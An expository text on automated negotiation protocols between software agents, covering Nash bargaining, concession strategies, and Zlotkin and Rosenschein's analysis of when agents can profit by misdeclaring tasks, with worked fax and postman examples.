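The proof starts with the available deal whose utilities have the largest product. The fourth condition allows both agents' utilities to be rescaled so that this deal gives each of them 1. All the available deals must then lie on or below the line where the two utilities add up to 2. If a deal lay above that line, the agents could hold a lottery between it and the first deal, with a small chance of the new one, and their expected utilities would have a product above 1, the maximum.

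Nash then drew a square around all the possible deals, symmetric between the agents, with one side on that line. If every point in the square were a possible deal, the second and third conditions would select the point that gives each agent 1, since it is the only one that treats them equally and leaves no room for improvement. By the last condition, removing the points that aren't possible deals doesn't change the choice.

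In the fax example, the product is largest when agent 1 calls London and agent 2 calls the other two cities. Suppose agent 2 kept its accounts in cents, so its utilities from the five deals were 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400. A rule that chose the largest total would give agent 2 the entire saving. The product rule would still choose the same deal, because all the products would be 100 times larger.

The product rule can give the agents unequal gains. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's values for these things, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The two gains cannot be compared, because each man's values are on an arbitrary scale of his own. If they could also pay each other in money, and each valued it in proportion to the amount, they would end up with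 the same profit.

### Deals that can't be divided

Nash's proof assumes that the available pairs of utilities form a *convex* set, which means that every point on the straight line between any two of them is also available. Lotteries between deals provide these intermediate points, so a committee that permits only pure deals gives up this assumption. This does no harm in the fax example, because one of the five deals happens to lie exactly in the middle.

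The assumption matters more if both agents have faxes for London and Rome. Each would pay 6 alone, but together they would pay only 6, a joint saving of 6. The negotiation set has four pure deals, with utilities of 6 and 0, 4 and 2, 2 and 4, and 0 and 6. The agents are in identical positions, but no pure deal treats them equally. The two middle deals tie for the largest product of utilities, 8, so the product rule no longer selects a single deal.

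Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume neither convexity nor independence of irrelevant alternatives in their own work, though they say that independence holds in some cases. If several deals have the largest product, the mechanism chooses among those with the largest total, at random if necessary. In this example, it tosses a coin to decide which agent calls London and which calls Rome. The result is a mixed deal, even though neither agent may propose one.

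*Rules of Encounter* then defines a broad class of *product-maximizing mechanisms*. In each, the protocol treats the agents symmetrically, the recommended strategy is in equilibrium with itself, and agents that use it reach a deal with the largest product. Results about the whole class save the committee work, because it can replace one procedure in the class with another and keep the guarantees. But it must first check that the new procedure belongs to the class, which is harder than it looks.

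### Bargaining by concessions

The best-known procedure is the *monotonic concession protocol*. Each agent begins with a deal that suits itself and then gives ground, much as people do when they haggle:

1. In every round, both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. After the first round, an agent must either repeat its last offer or make one that is better for the other agent. It can never take back a concession.
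3. The agents reach agreement when one of them offers the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would give it. If both do so in the same round with different offers of equal product, a coin decides which deal they carry out.
4. If both agents repeat their offers in the same round, the talks end with the conflict deal.

The process has to end, because the number of pure deals is finite and each concession moves an agent further through them. Endriss (2006) notes in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* that a program could still get stuck while working out its next move. A deadline would fix this, for example by treating an agent that doesn't answer within a minute as having refused to concede.

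An agent can easily check that its opponent obeys the rules, since it only has to see whether the new offer is better for itself. Making a concession requires more information, because the agent has to know what the other would prefer. The fax agents can work this out from the price list if they have shown each other their lists of cities.

The protocol doesn't determine who should concede or by how much. Zlotkin and Rosenschein recommend a strategy based on the work of the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who published his theory of bargaining in 1930. An agent starts with the deal in the negotiation set that is best for itself. In each round, it then works out a figure for both agents that measures how willing they should be to risk a breakdown:

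risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) ÷ utility of own offer

The numerator is what an agent loses by accepting the other's offer, and the denominator is what it loses if the talks fail. If its own offer is worth nothing to it, its risk is 1. The agent with the lower risk concedes, because a breakdown would hurt it more relative to giving in. If the risks are equal, both concede. An agent makes the smallest concession that puts the other under pressure to concede next.

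In the fax example, agent 1 opens with the deal that gives it 4 and agent 2 nothing, written (4, 0), and agent 2 opens with (0, 4). Each would lose its whole 4 by accepting the other's offer, so both have a risk of 1 and both concede. The offers are now (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each would now lose 2 of its 3 by accepting, so both have a risk of 2/3 and concede again. In the third round both propose (2, 2), so they reach agreement.

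Agent 1 would gain nothing by being stubborn. Suppose it repeats (3, 1) in the third round while agent 2 moves to (2, 2). Agent 1 would now lose 1 out of 3 by accepting agent 2's offer, while agent 2 would lose 1 out of 2 by accepting agent 1's. Agent 1 has the lower risk, so it should concede next. If it refuses again, agent 2 will also repeat its offer, and both will get nothing.

### Why the lower risk should concede

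Zeuthen's rule has some intuitive appeal, but other rules might too. Harsanyi (1956) linked it to Nash's solution in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. Endriss's (2006) lecture slides, *Bilateral Negotiation*, go through the argument step by step. Suppose the offers are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Agent 1 can settle for 1, or it can hold out for 3 and perhaps get nothing. If the chance of a breakdown is 2/3, holding out is worth a third of 3, or 1, on average, the same as settling. Agent 1's risk figure of 2/3 is therefore the highest chance of a breakdown it should accept.

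To get from there to a rule about who concedes, Harsanyi assumed that both agents reason in the same way and that each can correctly estimate how likely the other is to refuse. The second assumption seems demanding, even for programs. Endriss also notes that the calculation ignores the possibility that both agents concede at once and a coin toss decides the outcome. Allowing for this lowers one agent's highest acceptable chance of a breakdown in the example from 2/3 to 1/2, but it lowers the other agent's figure in the same way, so the same agent concedes.

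The rule leads to the largest product because of some simple algebra. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two agents' offers, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ their utilities. Agent 1 concedes when its risk is no higher than agent 2's:

1 − *u*₁(*x*₂) / *u*₁(*x*₁) ≤ 1 − *u*₂(*x*₁) / *u*₂(*x*₂)

If both agents' own offers are worth something to them, this is the same as:

*u*₁(*x*₁) × *u*₂(*x*₁) ≤ *u*₁(*x*₂) × *u*₂(*x*₂)

So an agent concedes whenever its own offer doesn't have the larger product. In the fax example, each offer's product rises from 0 to 3 to 4. The concessions lead to this result even if the agents don't care about the product or calculate it.

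### A tie at the last step

If both agents have faxes for London and Rome, the offers soon reach (4, 2) and (2, 4). Both agents have a risk of 1/2, so both should concede. Each then proposes what the other had asked for, and a coin toss between the two proposals gives each agent 3 on average. But one concession would have been enough, so if agent 1 knows that agent 2 will follow the strategy, it can repeat its offer and get 4. If both agents repeat their offers, the negotiation fails and both get nothing. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

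Zlotkin and Rosenschein repair the strategy by making the agents choose at random at this point. In equilibrium, each concedes here with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, conceding yields 3 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 8/3. Holding out yields 4 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, also an average of 8/3. The strategy is now stable, but both agents hold out one time in nine, which lowers each agent's average from 3 to 8/3.

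*Rules of Encounter* calls this the only equilibrium of the last step, but there are two others, in which one agent always holds out and the other always gives way. A committee that wants to recommend the same strategy to everybody can't use these, because two identical programs would have no way to determine which should give way.

The loss can be much larger than one failure in nine. The 1989 paper introduces the problem with two postmen who each have a letter for the same address. The equivalent here is that both fax agents have only London to call, and the offers are (4, 0) and (0, 4). An agent that gives way to an opponent that holds out gets nothing, the same as in a breakdown, so holding out is better if there is any chance that the opponent will give way. The only equilibrium in which both agents use the same strategy is therefore one in which both always hold out. The repaired strategy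 never reaches a deal in the example that motivated the repair, and the agents lose the whole saving.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wrote in 1996 that the concession protocol has a product-maximizing equilibrium strategy for every type of deal, and cited the 1989 paper for the strategies. That claim is too strong for pure deals. Endriss observes that the repair makes the strategy stable but less efficient. A committee therefore cannot assume that results about product-maximizing mechanisms apply to this protocol when agents may propose only pure deals.

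Permitting mixed deals solves the problem, because the agents can then meet in the middle. In the case with two identical lists, both can propose a fair coin toss worth 3 to each of them, and neither has a final concession to hold back. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that Zeuthen's original strategy is in equilibrium for negotiation over mixed deals. A smaller difficulty is that a coin of any weight allows infinitely many deals, so two agents could keep making ever smaller concessions without agreeing. The committee would have to set a minimum concession, perhaps one percentage point on the coin.

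### One offer each

A much simpler procedure is the *one-step protocol*, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin describe in their book. Each agent submits a single deal. The deal with the larger product of utilities wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. An agent's best plan is to find all the deals with the largest product and submit the one it prefers.

In the main fax example, both agents submit (2, 2). If both have faxes for London and Rome, agent 1 submits (4, 2) and agent 2 submits (2, 4), and the coin toss gives them 3 each on average. If both have faxes only for London, every deal in the negotiation set has a product of zero, so they submit (4, 0) and (0, 4) and get 2 each on average. The talks never break down over who should make the last concession. If an agent submitted a greedier deal with a smaller product, the other agent's deal would be chosen.

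The recommended strategy is in Nash equilibrium but is not dominant. Suppose that in the main example agent 2 carelessly submits (0, 4), which has a product of zero. Agent 1 could then win with (3, 1), whose product is 3, instead of settling for (2, 2). An agent therefore benefits from knowing whether its opponent is competent, whereas a carrier in the second-price telephone auction didn't need to know anything about its rivals.

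Endriss asks why anyone should accept such a one-step protocol. The question is a good one, because a company that doubts Nash's conditions has no reason to agree to rules that choose the deal with the largest product outright. It might more readily accept the concession protocol's series of offers and concessions, and find that a sensible strategy leads to the same deal. Endriss remains interested in the concession protocol because it resembles the way people naturally negotiate and offers a starting point for negotiation among more than two agents.

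The concession protocol's resemblance to human haggling doesn't seem worth much when the agents are two programs that know each other's tasks. Both protocols require the agents to know each other's utilities, and both aim for the same deal. The one-step protocol reaches it in one round and avoids a game of chicken, in which both agents could refuse to concede and lose the saving. The concession protocol's main advantage may be that it is easier to persuade the engineers on the committee to accept it, because they can see how it reaches the outcome.

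### Is an equal split fair?

Each fax agent saves 2, and this equality is no accident. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that in any two-agent subadditive domain, a product-maximizing mechanism over mixed deals divides the saving equally. The proof starts from the fact that one agent can always do all the work at least as cheaply as two agents can do it in parts. If a mixed deal cost more in total than *c*(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂), where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the two agents' task sets, an all-or-nothing deal with the right coin would leave one agent's expected cost the same and lower the other's. Every deal in the negotiation set therefore shares out the same total saving:

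*S* = *c*(*T*₁) + *c*(*T*₂) − *c*(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂)

If agent 1 gets *u*, agent 2 gets *S* − *u*. The product *u*(*S* − *u*) is largest when *u* is half of *S*. An all-or-nothing deal can always produce this split. The chance that agent 1 does everything has to be:

*p* = (*c*(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂) + *c*(*T*₁) − *c*(*T*₂)) / (2 × *c*(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂))

For the fax agents this is (9 + 6 − 7) / 18, or 4/9.

The argument fails in the delivery domain, which is not subadditive. Suppose both agents have containers for the same two warehouses, which are a mile away in opposite directions, so either agent would travel 3 miles to visit both alone. If they take one warehouse each, they travel 1 mile each and save 2. If they flip a fair coin to decide who visits both, each travels 1.5 miles on average and saves only 1.5.

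The survey *Bargaining and the theory of cooperative games* also covers two alternatives to Nash's rule for dividing the gains from a bargain. The egalitarian solution gives both sides the same gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most that each side could have gained. The committee doesn't have to choose between the three rules here. With mixed deals in a subadditive domain, the most that either agent can gain is the whole saving, so all three rules divide it equally.

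A company might still object to comparing savings. In the pure deal that saves each agent 2, agent 1 pays 4 for London while agent 2 pays 5 for Rome and Paris, so agent 2 would rather have agent 1's part. If the companies thought it fair to do equal work, they could toss a fair coin to decide who does which part. Both would then pay 4.5 on average, but agent 1 would save only 1.5 and agent 2 would save 2.5. This deal is also in the negotiation set, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer either deal.

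The two ideas of fairness differ more when one agent has much more to do. Suppose agent 1 has only a fax for London, which costs 4 to send, and agent 2 has faxes for all three cities, which cost 9 in total. Together they can again save 4. Under an equal split of the savings, agent 1 pays 2 and agent 2 pays 7, so agent 1's bill falls by half and agent 2's by less than a quarter. If they instead shared the joint cost of 9 in proportion to what each would pay alone, agent 1 would pay about 2.8 and agent 2 about 6.2.

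The equal split has a good defense in the fax domain because each agent pays for the cities that only it needs and half the price of the cities that both need. In this example, agent 1 pays half the price of London, and agent 2 pays the other half plus the price of Rome and Paris. The defense is weaker for postmen on a street map, because a saving there may come from the shape of the whole route rather than from a particular letter that both agents have.

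Nash described the third condition, symmetry, as expressing equal bargaining skill, which concerns how much two people can get out of each other. The product rule accordingly rewards an agent for having a good alternative to a deal. In the main example, if another office offers to send agent 1's faxes for 5 instead of 6, a deal with agent 2 can save only 3, and each agent gets 1.5 of that. Agent 1 then pays 3.5 instead of 4, and agent 2 pays 5.5 instead of 5, though nothing about agent 2's own faxes has changed. If agent 2 had no way to check the offer, agent 1 would get the same discount by inventing it.

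## Testing whether an agent can gain by lying

The bargaining procedures described so far require each agent to know what the other has to do. If the lists are private, Zlotkin and Rosenschein add a preliminary round in which both agents declare their tasks at the same moment. The agents then negotiate as if both declarations were true. Both know the map and the prices, so an agent can lie only about its own list. (Agents whose goals conflict can also lie about what they want and what it is worth to them.)

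An agent can lie in three ways. It can *hide* a task by leaving it off the list and doing it later on its own. It can also declare a *phantom*, which is an invented task that it could not produce if asked, or a *decoy*, which is an invented task that it can produce on demand. A postman can easily write a letter to back up a false claim, so his invented letters are decoys. A parent in a carpool who invents a fourth child can't produce one, so that child is a phantom.

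Leaving out the declaration round wouldn't prevent any of this. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that an agent can also lie implicitly, by bargaining as if it had a different list.

### A hidden letter on a loop

Eight street corners, *a* to *h*, form a loop, each one unit from the next, with the post office at *a*. Agent 1 has a letter for *b*, one unit away, and another for *f*, three units away in the other direction. Agent 2 has a letter for *e*, on the far side of the loop. Working alone, each agent would walk 8 units, but a single walk around the loop would deliver all three letters.

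Suppose the rules permit only pure deals and both agents are honest. The negotiation set then contains two deals: agent 1 delivers everything, or agent 2 does. Under the one-step protocol a coin toss decides between them, so each agent expects to walk 4 units.

Now suppose agent 1 hides the letter for *b*. Its declared list contains only *f*, which it could deliver alone by walking 6 units, so it can refuse to walk the whole 8-unit loop. Agent 2 has to walk 8 units anyway to reach *e*, and it can pass *f* on the way. The only deal left in the negotiation set is for agent 2 to deliver both declared letters. Agent 1 walks 2 units, to *b* and back, and agent 2 walks 8.

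All-or-nothing deals remove the profit from this lie. The lottery has to give both agents the same declared saving, so the chance that agent 1 delivers everything is (8 + 6 − 8) / 16, or 3/8. If it loses the toss, it walks the loop and drops off the hidden letter as it passes *b*. If it wins, it still has to make its own trip to *b*. Its expected distance is:

(3/8 × 8) + (5/8 × 2) = 4.25

If the agent had been honest, it would have walked 4 units on average. The lie reduces its chance of walking the loop from 1/2 to 3/8, which saves 1 unit on average, but the separate trip to *b* adds 1.25. With pure deals, a small change in the declared list could move the whole loop from one agent to the other, while with a lottery it changes only each agent's chance of walking the loop.

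### Invented letters

An agent can also gain from a phantom under pure deals. Suppose the post office stands on a straight road, with a near house one unit to the right and a far house two units to the left. Both agents have letters for both houses, so each would walk 6 units alone. If they are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes to the near house and who goes to the far one. One walks 2 units and the other 4, an average of 3.

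Agent 1 now claims to have another letter, for an address three units beyond the near house. Agent 2 won't take the right-hand side of the road, because walking to the phantom address and back would take it 8 units, more than the 6 it would walk if it worked alone. Agent 1 therefore gets the right-hand side and agent 2 the left. Agent 1 walks only to the near house and back, which takes 2 units. Agent 2 can check whether agent 1 delivered agent 2's letter, but not whether agent 1 delivered a letter of its own, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this lie "safe".

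Under all-or-nothing deals, the same claim makes agent 1 worse off. It declares a list that would require it to travel a distance of 12 alone, so its chance of having to deliver everything rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and its real expected distance rises from 3 to 4.5. It may also get caught, because one time in four agent 2 has to deliver everything and asks for a letter that doesn't exist.

The decoy is harder to defeat. It works on the map with the shortcut, where corners *a* to *g* form a loop of 7 units and *h* lies halfway along a two-unit shortcut between *a* and *d*. Agent 1 has letters for *d*, *e*, *f* and *g* and would travel 6 units to deliver them alone. Agent 2 has letters for *b* and *c* and would travel 4. One agent could deliver all the letters in 7. If both agents are honest, the all-or-nothing deal gives agent 1 a 9/14 chance of making every delivery, and each agent saves 1.5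 units on average.

If agent 1 adds a decoy letter for *h*, its own declared cost stays at 6, because it passes *h* anyway. The declared joint cost rises to 9, because the best route for all the real letters doesn't go near *h*. Agent 1's chance of having to deliver everything falls to 11/18. If it has to, it skips *h* and walks 7 units, so it expects to walk about 4.28 units instead of 4.5. Agent 2 expects to walk 3.5 units instead of 2.5. Agent 1 gains about 0.22 and agent 2 loses 1, and the difference is extra walking to deliver a worthless letter.

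Agent 1 doesn't need to know agent 2's addresses to do this. Rearranged, the formula for agent 1's chance of doing everything is:

*p* = 1/2 + (*c*(*T*₁) − *c*(*T*₂)) / (2 × *c*(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂))

If agent 1's list costs more than agent 2's, the fraction is positive, and raising the joint cost lowers *p* toward 1/2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore describe a default lie for the agent with the costlier list: adding decoys along the route it would walk alone. The agent gains if the decoys are off the joint route, and nothing changes if they are on it. To use this lie, the agent only has to know that its list costs more than the other's.

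### The table

The 1996 paper collects the results for two agents and all product-maximizing mechanisms in a table of 27 cells. In the version below, bold type marks the eight cells that Zlotkin and Rosenschein established directly. Daggers, added here, mark three cells that need a condition missing from the original.

| Domain | Deals | Hidden | Phantom | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | L | L | L |
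| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | **T**† | T/P | **L** |
| Subadditive | Mixed | L | **T/P** | L |
| Concave | Pure | L | **L** | L |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | T† | T | T |
| Concave | Mixed | L | T | **T** |
| Modular | Pure | **L** | T | **T** |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | T† | T | T |
| Modular | Mixed | **L** | T | T |

T means that an agent gains nothing from the lie in any encounter in any domain of that class. L means that an agent gains from it in at least one encounter, possibly a rare one, in at least one such domain. T/P means that an agent might gain if the lie went unnoticed, but the other agent has some chance of discovering it, so a large enough penalty makes honesty the better choice.

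Eight results are enough to fill the table because the cells depend on each other in three ways:

- Every modular domain is concave and every concave domain is subadditive. A T therefore carries over to the narrower classes, and an L to the broader ones.
- In a subadditive domain, an all-or-nothing deal is always among the mixed deals with the largest product. If a lie can't pay under mixed deals in general, it can't pay under all-or-nothing deals. In the other direction, Zlotkin and Rosenschein carry an L from all-or-nothing deals to mixed deals, because the mechanism might choose the all-or-nothing one.
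- A phantom is a decoy that the liar can't back up. If decoys never pay, phantoms don't either, and if a phantom pays, a decoy for the same address would too.

The second point also explains the T/P cells. Under mixed deals, the honest agent may have to do everything, including the phantom task.

The number of L's falls from six in subadditive domains to four in concave ones and two in modular ones, both for hidden tasks. The fax domain shows how an agent can gain by hiding a task under pure deals, even in a modular domain. Suppose both agents have faxes for London and Rome, where calls cost 4 and 2. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the calls and save 3 each on average. If agent 1 hides its Rome fax, it seems to need only the London call. The deal with the largest product of apparent savings, 2 for each agent, then has agent 1 call Rome. Agent 1 sends its hidden fax along with agent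 2's and actually saves 4.

### Why invented tasks don't pay in a concave domain

The best-known result in the table is for concave domains with all-or-nothing deals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein claimed in 1993 that no lie could benefit an agent there, and the 1996 paper extends the claim to any combination of lies. For invented tasks, the claim is correct and the proof is short.

If agent 1 adds decoys to its list, the declared saving is *c*(*T*₁) + *c*(*T*₂) − *c*(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂), where *T*₁ includes the decoys. In a concave domain, the decoys add at least as much to agent 1's own cost as to the joint cost, because agent 1's list is part of the joint list. The declared saving therefore stays the same or rises.

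Agent 2 actually gets half of that declared saving, because its declaration was honest and the deal already allows for the distance it might have to walk with worthless letters. So agent 2 does at least as well as if agent 1 had told the truth.

But the total real saving can't have grown, because the agents still have to do all the genuine tasks between them, and that takes at least as much work as before. If agent 2's share of the saving is no smaller and the total is no larger, agent 1's share can't be larger. The proof also covers phantom tasks, because being unable to produce the task doesn't help the liar.

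On the map with the shortcut, the first step fails because the decoy for *h* adds 2 to the joint cost but nothing to agent 1's own cost. The declared saving therefore falls from 3 to 1, and agent 2's half of it falls too.

### Hiding by the agent with more work

The argument doesn't work for hidden tasks, because hiding usually lowers the declared saving and so hurts the honest agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give a separate proof that an agent never gains by hiding tasks under all-or-nothing deals in any subadditive domain. That proof contains a mistake, and the claim is false for an agent that has much more work than the other.

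Suppose connections cost 4 to London, 2 to Rome and 3 to Paris. Agent 1 has faxes for all three cities, which cost 9, and agent 2 has faxes for London and Rome, which cost 6. Sending all the faxes together costs 9. If both agents are honest, each saves 3, and agent 1 has a 2/3 chance of making all the calls, for an expected cost of 6.

Agent 1 now hides its fax for Rome and declares a list that costs 7. The joint cost is still 9, because agent 2 needs Rome as well. Agent 1's chance of making all the calls falls to (9 + 7 − 6) / 18, or 5/9. If it makes them, it pays 9 and sends the hidden fax in the same call as agent 2's. Otherwise it pays 2 to call Rome itself. Its expected cost is:

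(5/9 × 9) + (4/9 × 2) ≈ 5.89

Lying saves the agent a ninth of a unit and raises agent 2's expected cost from 3 to 4, even though the fax domain is modular, the best-behaved class in the table.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which replaces one factor in a product with a smaller one. This raises the product instead of lowering it if the other factor, *c*(*T*₂) − *c*(*T*₁), is negative, as it is whenever the liar's list has a higher cost than the other agent's.

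A corrected version is easy to prove. Let *l* be the cost of doing the hidden tasks alone, and *d* the amount by which hiding them lowers the joint cost. In a subadditive domain, *d* is at most *l*, and so is the fall in the liar's own declared cost. The liar's share of the declared work is half the joint cost plus half the difference between the two agents' own costs, so it falls by at most (*l* + *d*)/2. But the liar still has to do the hidden tasks. This adds *d* to its cost if it also does all the declared tasks, and *l* if the other agent does all the declared tasks. If the other agent does the declared tasks at least half the time, the added cost averages at least (*l* + *d*)/2, so the liar gains nothing.

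When the liar's declared list costs no more than the other agent's, the other agent does everything at least half the time. Hiding tasks can therefore benefit the liar only if its list still costs more than the other agent's without them. In the loop example, agent 1's declared list cost 6 and agent 2's cost 8, so the lie had to fail. In a concave domain, adding decoys to a list with hidden tasks only raises the liar's chance of having to do everything. An agent in such a domain therefore can't gain from any combination of lies if its true list costs no more than the other's.

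The same fax example contradicts claims in other papers. *Negotiation and Task Sharing* concludes that an agent never has a profitable safe lie if the agents always settle on an all-or-nothing deal. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) reports that no combination of lies benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals when the postmen's streets form a tree. The fax example applies here too, because three houses on separate streets from the post office, at distances of 2, 1 and 1.5, have the same costs as the three fax connections. *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends the claim about hiding to larger groups, with a rule that reduces to the all-or-nothing lottery when there are two agents.

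In a modular domain, an agent that hides shared tasks gains their cost multiplied by the amount by which its chance of doing everything still exceeds 1/2. This gain is at most a sixteenth of the joint cost, but the lie carries little risk. If the other agent turns out not to have the hidden task, the liar's expected cost is the same as if it had been honest. A company that regularly sends ten times as many faxes as its partner could therefore program its agent to leave one off the list every morning.

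General mixed deals give agents more ways to profit from hiding letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example has six houses, each one unit from the post office on its own street. Each agent has letters for five of the houses, and four of those addresses are the same for both agents. Honest agents save 4 each. If agent 1 hides a letter for one of the shared addresses, one possible deal puts that house and one other in the smaller part, and gives agent 1 a 3/4 chance of taking that part. Agent 1 then usually visits the hidden address anyway, so the agent saves 4.5 on average. Under the all-or-nothing deal, the same lie would save it only 3⅚.

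They average these two figures and conclude that the agent gains by lying. But 22 mixed deals tie for the largest product, and if the mechanism picks each with equal probability, the average is again 3⅚. This lie therefore helps the agent only if the rules favor the right kind of deal. The L in the table is still correct, because an agent with a longer list can gain by hiding even when the tied deals are equally likely.

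### Penalties for discovered lies

In their 1989 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein set the penalty for a discovered lie at infinity, so any chance of discovery deters an agent from lying. A real committee would probably want a finite penalty, because honest agents sometimes look like liars, for example when a customer cancels a delivery after the agent has declared it. An infinite penalty would make it irrational to declare anything that might fall through.

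To deter a lie, the penalty has to be larger than the gain divided by the chance of discovery. Suppose agent 1's extra letter on the map with the shortcut were a phantom. The lie would gain it 2/9 of a unit of walking, and there would be a 7/18 chance that agent 2 had to deliver everything and discovered the lie when it asked for the letter. Any penalty above 4/7 of a unit would therefore be enough. The chance of discovery can be much lower if the honest agent has little to do. If its own list takes 1 unit of walking and the declared lists together take 100, it might have to do everything only once in 200 encounters, and the penalty would have to exceed 200 times the gain.

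Such a penalty has no effect on decoys, since the liar can hand over a letter when asked. The committee could try to turn decoys into phantoms by requiring evidence that is expensive to fake. For example, a parcel firm might have to show a paid order from a customer for every address it declares, so that an empty box would no longer be enough.

Hidden tasks need a different check. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents can discover a lie only during the negotiation, so hiding a task is always safe. A committee that can inspect records afterwards could drop this assumption. In the last fax example, agent 1 has to call Rome separately in four cases out of nine, and the call would appear on its telephone bill. A penalty of more than a quarter of a unit would remove the gain from lying, provided someone checks the bill every time.

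### Conditions for honesty

Even a T without a dagger in the table means only that telling the truth is a best reply to an agent that also tells the truth. Suppose two fax agents both have faxes for all three cities. Neither can gain by lying if the other is honest, and each expects to pay 4.5. But if agent 1 hides its London fax anyway, agent 2 expects to pay 6.5 if it is honest and about 6.28 if it hides its Rome fax. An agent that expects to meet badly designed or dishonest agents may therefore have a reason to lie.

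The results also depend on each agent caring only about how much work it does on average. On the loop, an honest agent 1 walks either 8 units or nothing, with equal chances. If it hides the letter for *b*, it walks either 8 or 2, a distance that is longer on average but varies less. Suppose the burden of a walk is the square of its length, because long rounds make a postman late for everything else. The average burden is then 32 if the agent is honest and 26.5 if it lies. All-or-nothing deals discourage lying by exposing agents to large risks, so they work best for companies that meet often enough, or are rich enough, to ignore the outcome of a single toss.

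The theory doesn't cover agents that meet every day. Such an agent might learn from a partner's past declarations which lies would be profitable. It might also be able to punish a lie that it discovers too late to change the original deal.

### A checking procedure

A committee could use the table, with the correction for hidden tasks, in the following order:

1. *List the possible lies.* For each type of task, find out whether an agent could do it later without anyone noticing, whether it could invent one, and what it would cost to produce an invented one on demand. In the database domain, for instance, any agent can make up a query for free, so every invented query is a decoy.
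2. *Prove the class of the domain.* If the proof covers only subadditivity, use the subadditive rows, even if every example anyone has tried looks concave.
3. *Read across the row for each permitted type of deal.* Ignore the columns for lies that are impossible in this domain.
4. *Compare the agents' workloads.* For a T with a dagger, check whether one agent's list will often cost much more than the other's. If so, treat the cell as an L for that agent.
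5. *Set the penalties.* For a T/P, estimate the largest gain and the smallest chance of discovery, and make sure that someone can collect the penalty.
6. *Measure the L's.* Calculate how often a lie would pay in realistic encounters, how much it would gain, and what the liar would have to know.

A computer can do much of the last step. Ten possible addresses give 1,024 possible lists, and about a billion combinations of two true lists and one false declaration. After calculating the cost of each list once, a program needs only simple arithmetic to compare the combinations. Such a search is worth running on the T's as well. Three fax connections give only 512 combinations, including the counterexample above.

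The two parcel firms in an ordinary city are in a subadditive domain that is not concave. Either firm can create a decoy by filling an empty box, and can gain from doing so under all three deal types. The firm with the longer round could use the default lie every morning by adding boxes for addresses its vans already pass. Requiring customer orders would turn these decoys into phantoms, which a penalty can deter under all-or-nothing deals. The committee would also have to watch for vans, especially the larger firm's, making separate trips to undeclared addresses.

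## Negotiating when goals conflict

Two parcel firms that share a single loading bay must agree on who uses it as well as who takes which parcel. If both need the bay all morning, no plan will satisfy both. *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1990) presented a first model of encounters in which the agents may have no acceptable deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein developed the model furthest in their 1996 paper on state-oriented domains.

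### States, joint plans and roles

Formally, a state-oriented domain has four components, ⟨*S*, *A*, *J*, *c*⟩:

- *S* is the set of all possible states of the world.
- *A* is the list of agents.
- *J* is the set of joint plans. A joint plan moves the world from one state to another, and lays down what each agent does and in what order. One agent's part in it is its *role*.
- *c* gives the cost of every role in every joint plan.

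An encounter consists of a starting state and, for each agent, the set of final states that it would accept. Agents can take part in a joint plan even if they want different things. A role takes the same effort whichever agent performs it, so two agents can agree on a plan and then assign the roles by tossing a weighted coin, which is the new form of the mixed deal.

Suppose the couple with one car each work 20 minutes from home, and the only cost is time at the wheel. If he takes the car, the side effect is that she can't drive to work. They can avoid this with a joint plan in which one drives, drops the other off and goes on to the second office. If the offices are 10 minutes apart, the driver spends 30 minutes at the wheel, less than the 40 that two separate trips would take. If the offices are on opposite sides of town, 40 minutes apart, the driver spends 60. Side effects can also lower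 costs, as when she drives to the baseball game and leaves the garage free for his carpentry.

### Cooperation, compromise and conflict

Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what the agents would pay to reach their goals alone, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the costs of the two roles in a joint plan that satisfies both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that the agents have a deal that costs neither of them more than acting alone if, and only if, some such plan meets two conditions:

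- The sum condition: *r*₁ + *r*₂ ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂
- The min condition: min(*r*₁, *r*₂) ≤ min(*c*₁, *c*₂)

The second condition is necessary because a lottery over two roles can't bring either agent's expected cost below that of the lighter role. Together, the two conditions are sufficient. If neither agent would accept the heavier role outright, they can weight the lottery so that the agent with the lower stand-alone cost has an expected cost equal to it. By the sum condition, the other agent's expected cost is then no higher than its own stand-alone cost.

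The standard test case is a table with a few numbered slots that can each hold a stack of blocks. Picking up or putting down a block costs 1, and an agent can hold only one block at a time. In each encounter below, a white block starts in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2. In the second encounter, slot 3 also starts with two gray blocks.

| Encounter | Agent 1's goal | Agent 2's goal | Cost alone | Cost of satisfying both |
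|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | White alone in slot 2 | Black alone in slot 1 | 4 each | 2 each |
| Compromise | White on any block in slot 2 | Black on any block in slot 1 | 2 each | 8 in total (roles of 6 and 2) |
| Conflict | White on black in slot 2 | Black on white in slot 1 | 2 each | Impossible |

In the cooperative encounter, an agent working alone has to move the other's block to slot 3 first, while two agents can lift both blocks at once and swap them, so each benefits from the other's presence. In the compromise encounter, the plan that takes each agent the least work uses the other's block as a base. To satisfy both, they have to move a gray block under each colored one, so at least one of them does more work than it would have done alone. An encounter can also be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other. Task-oriented domains contain only cooperative encounters.

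### What a goal is worth

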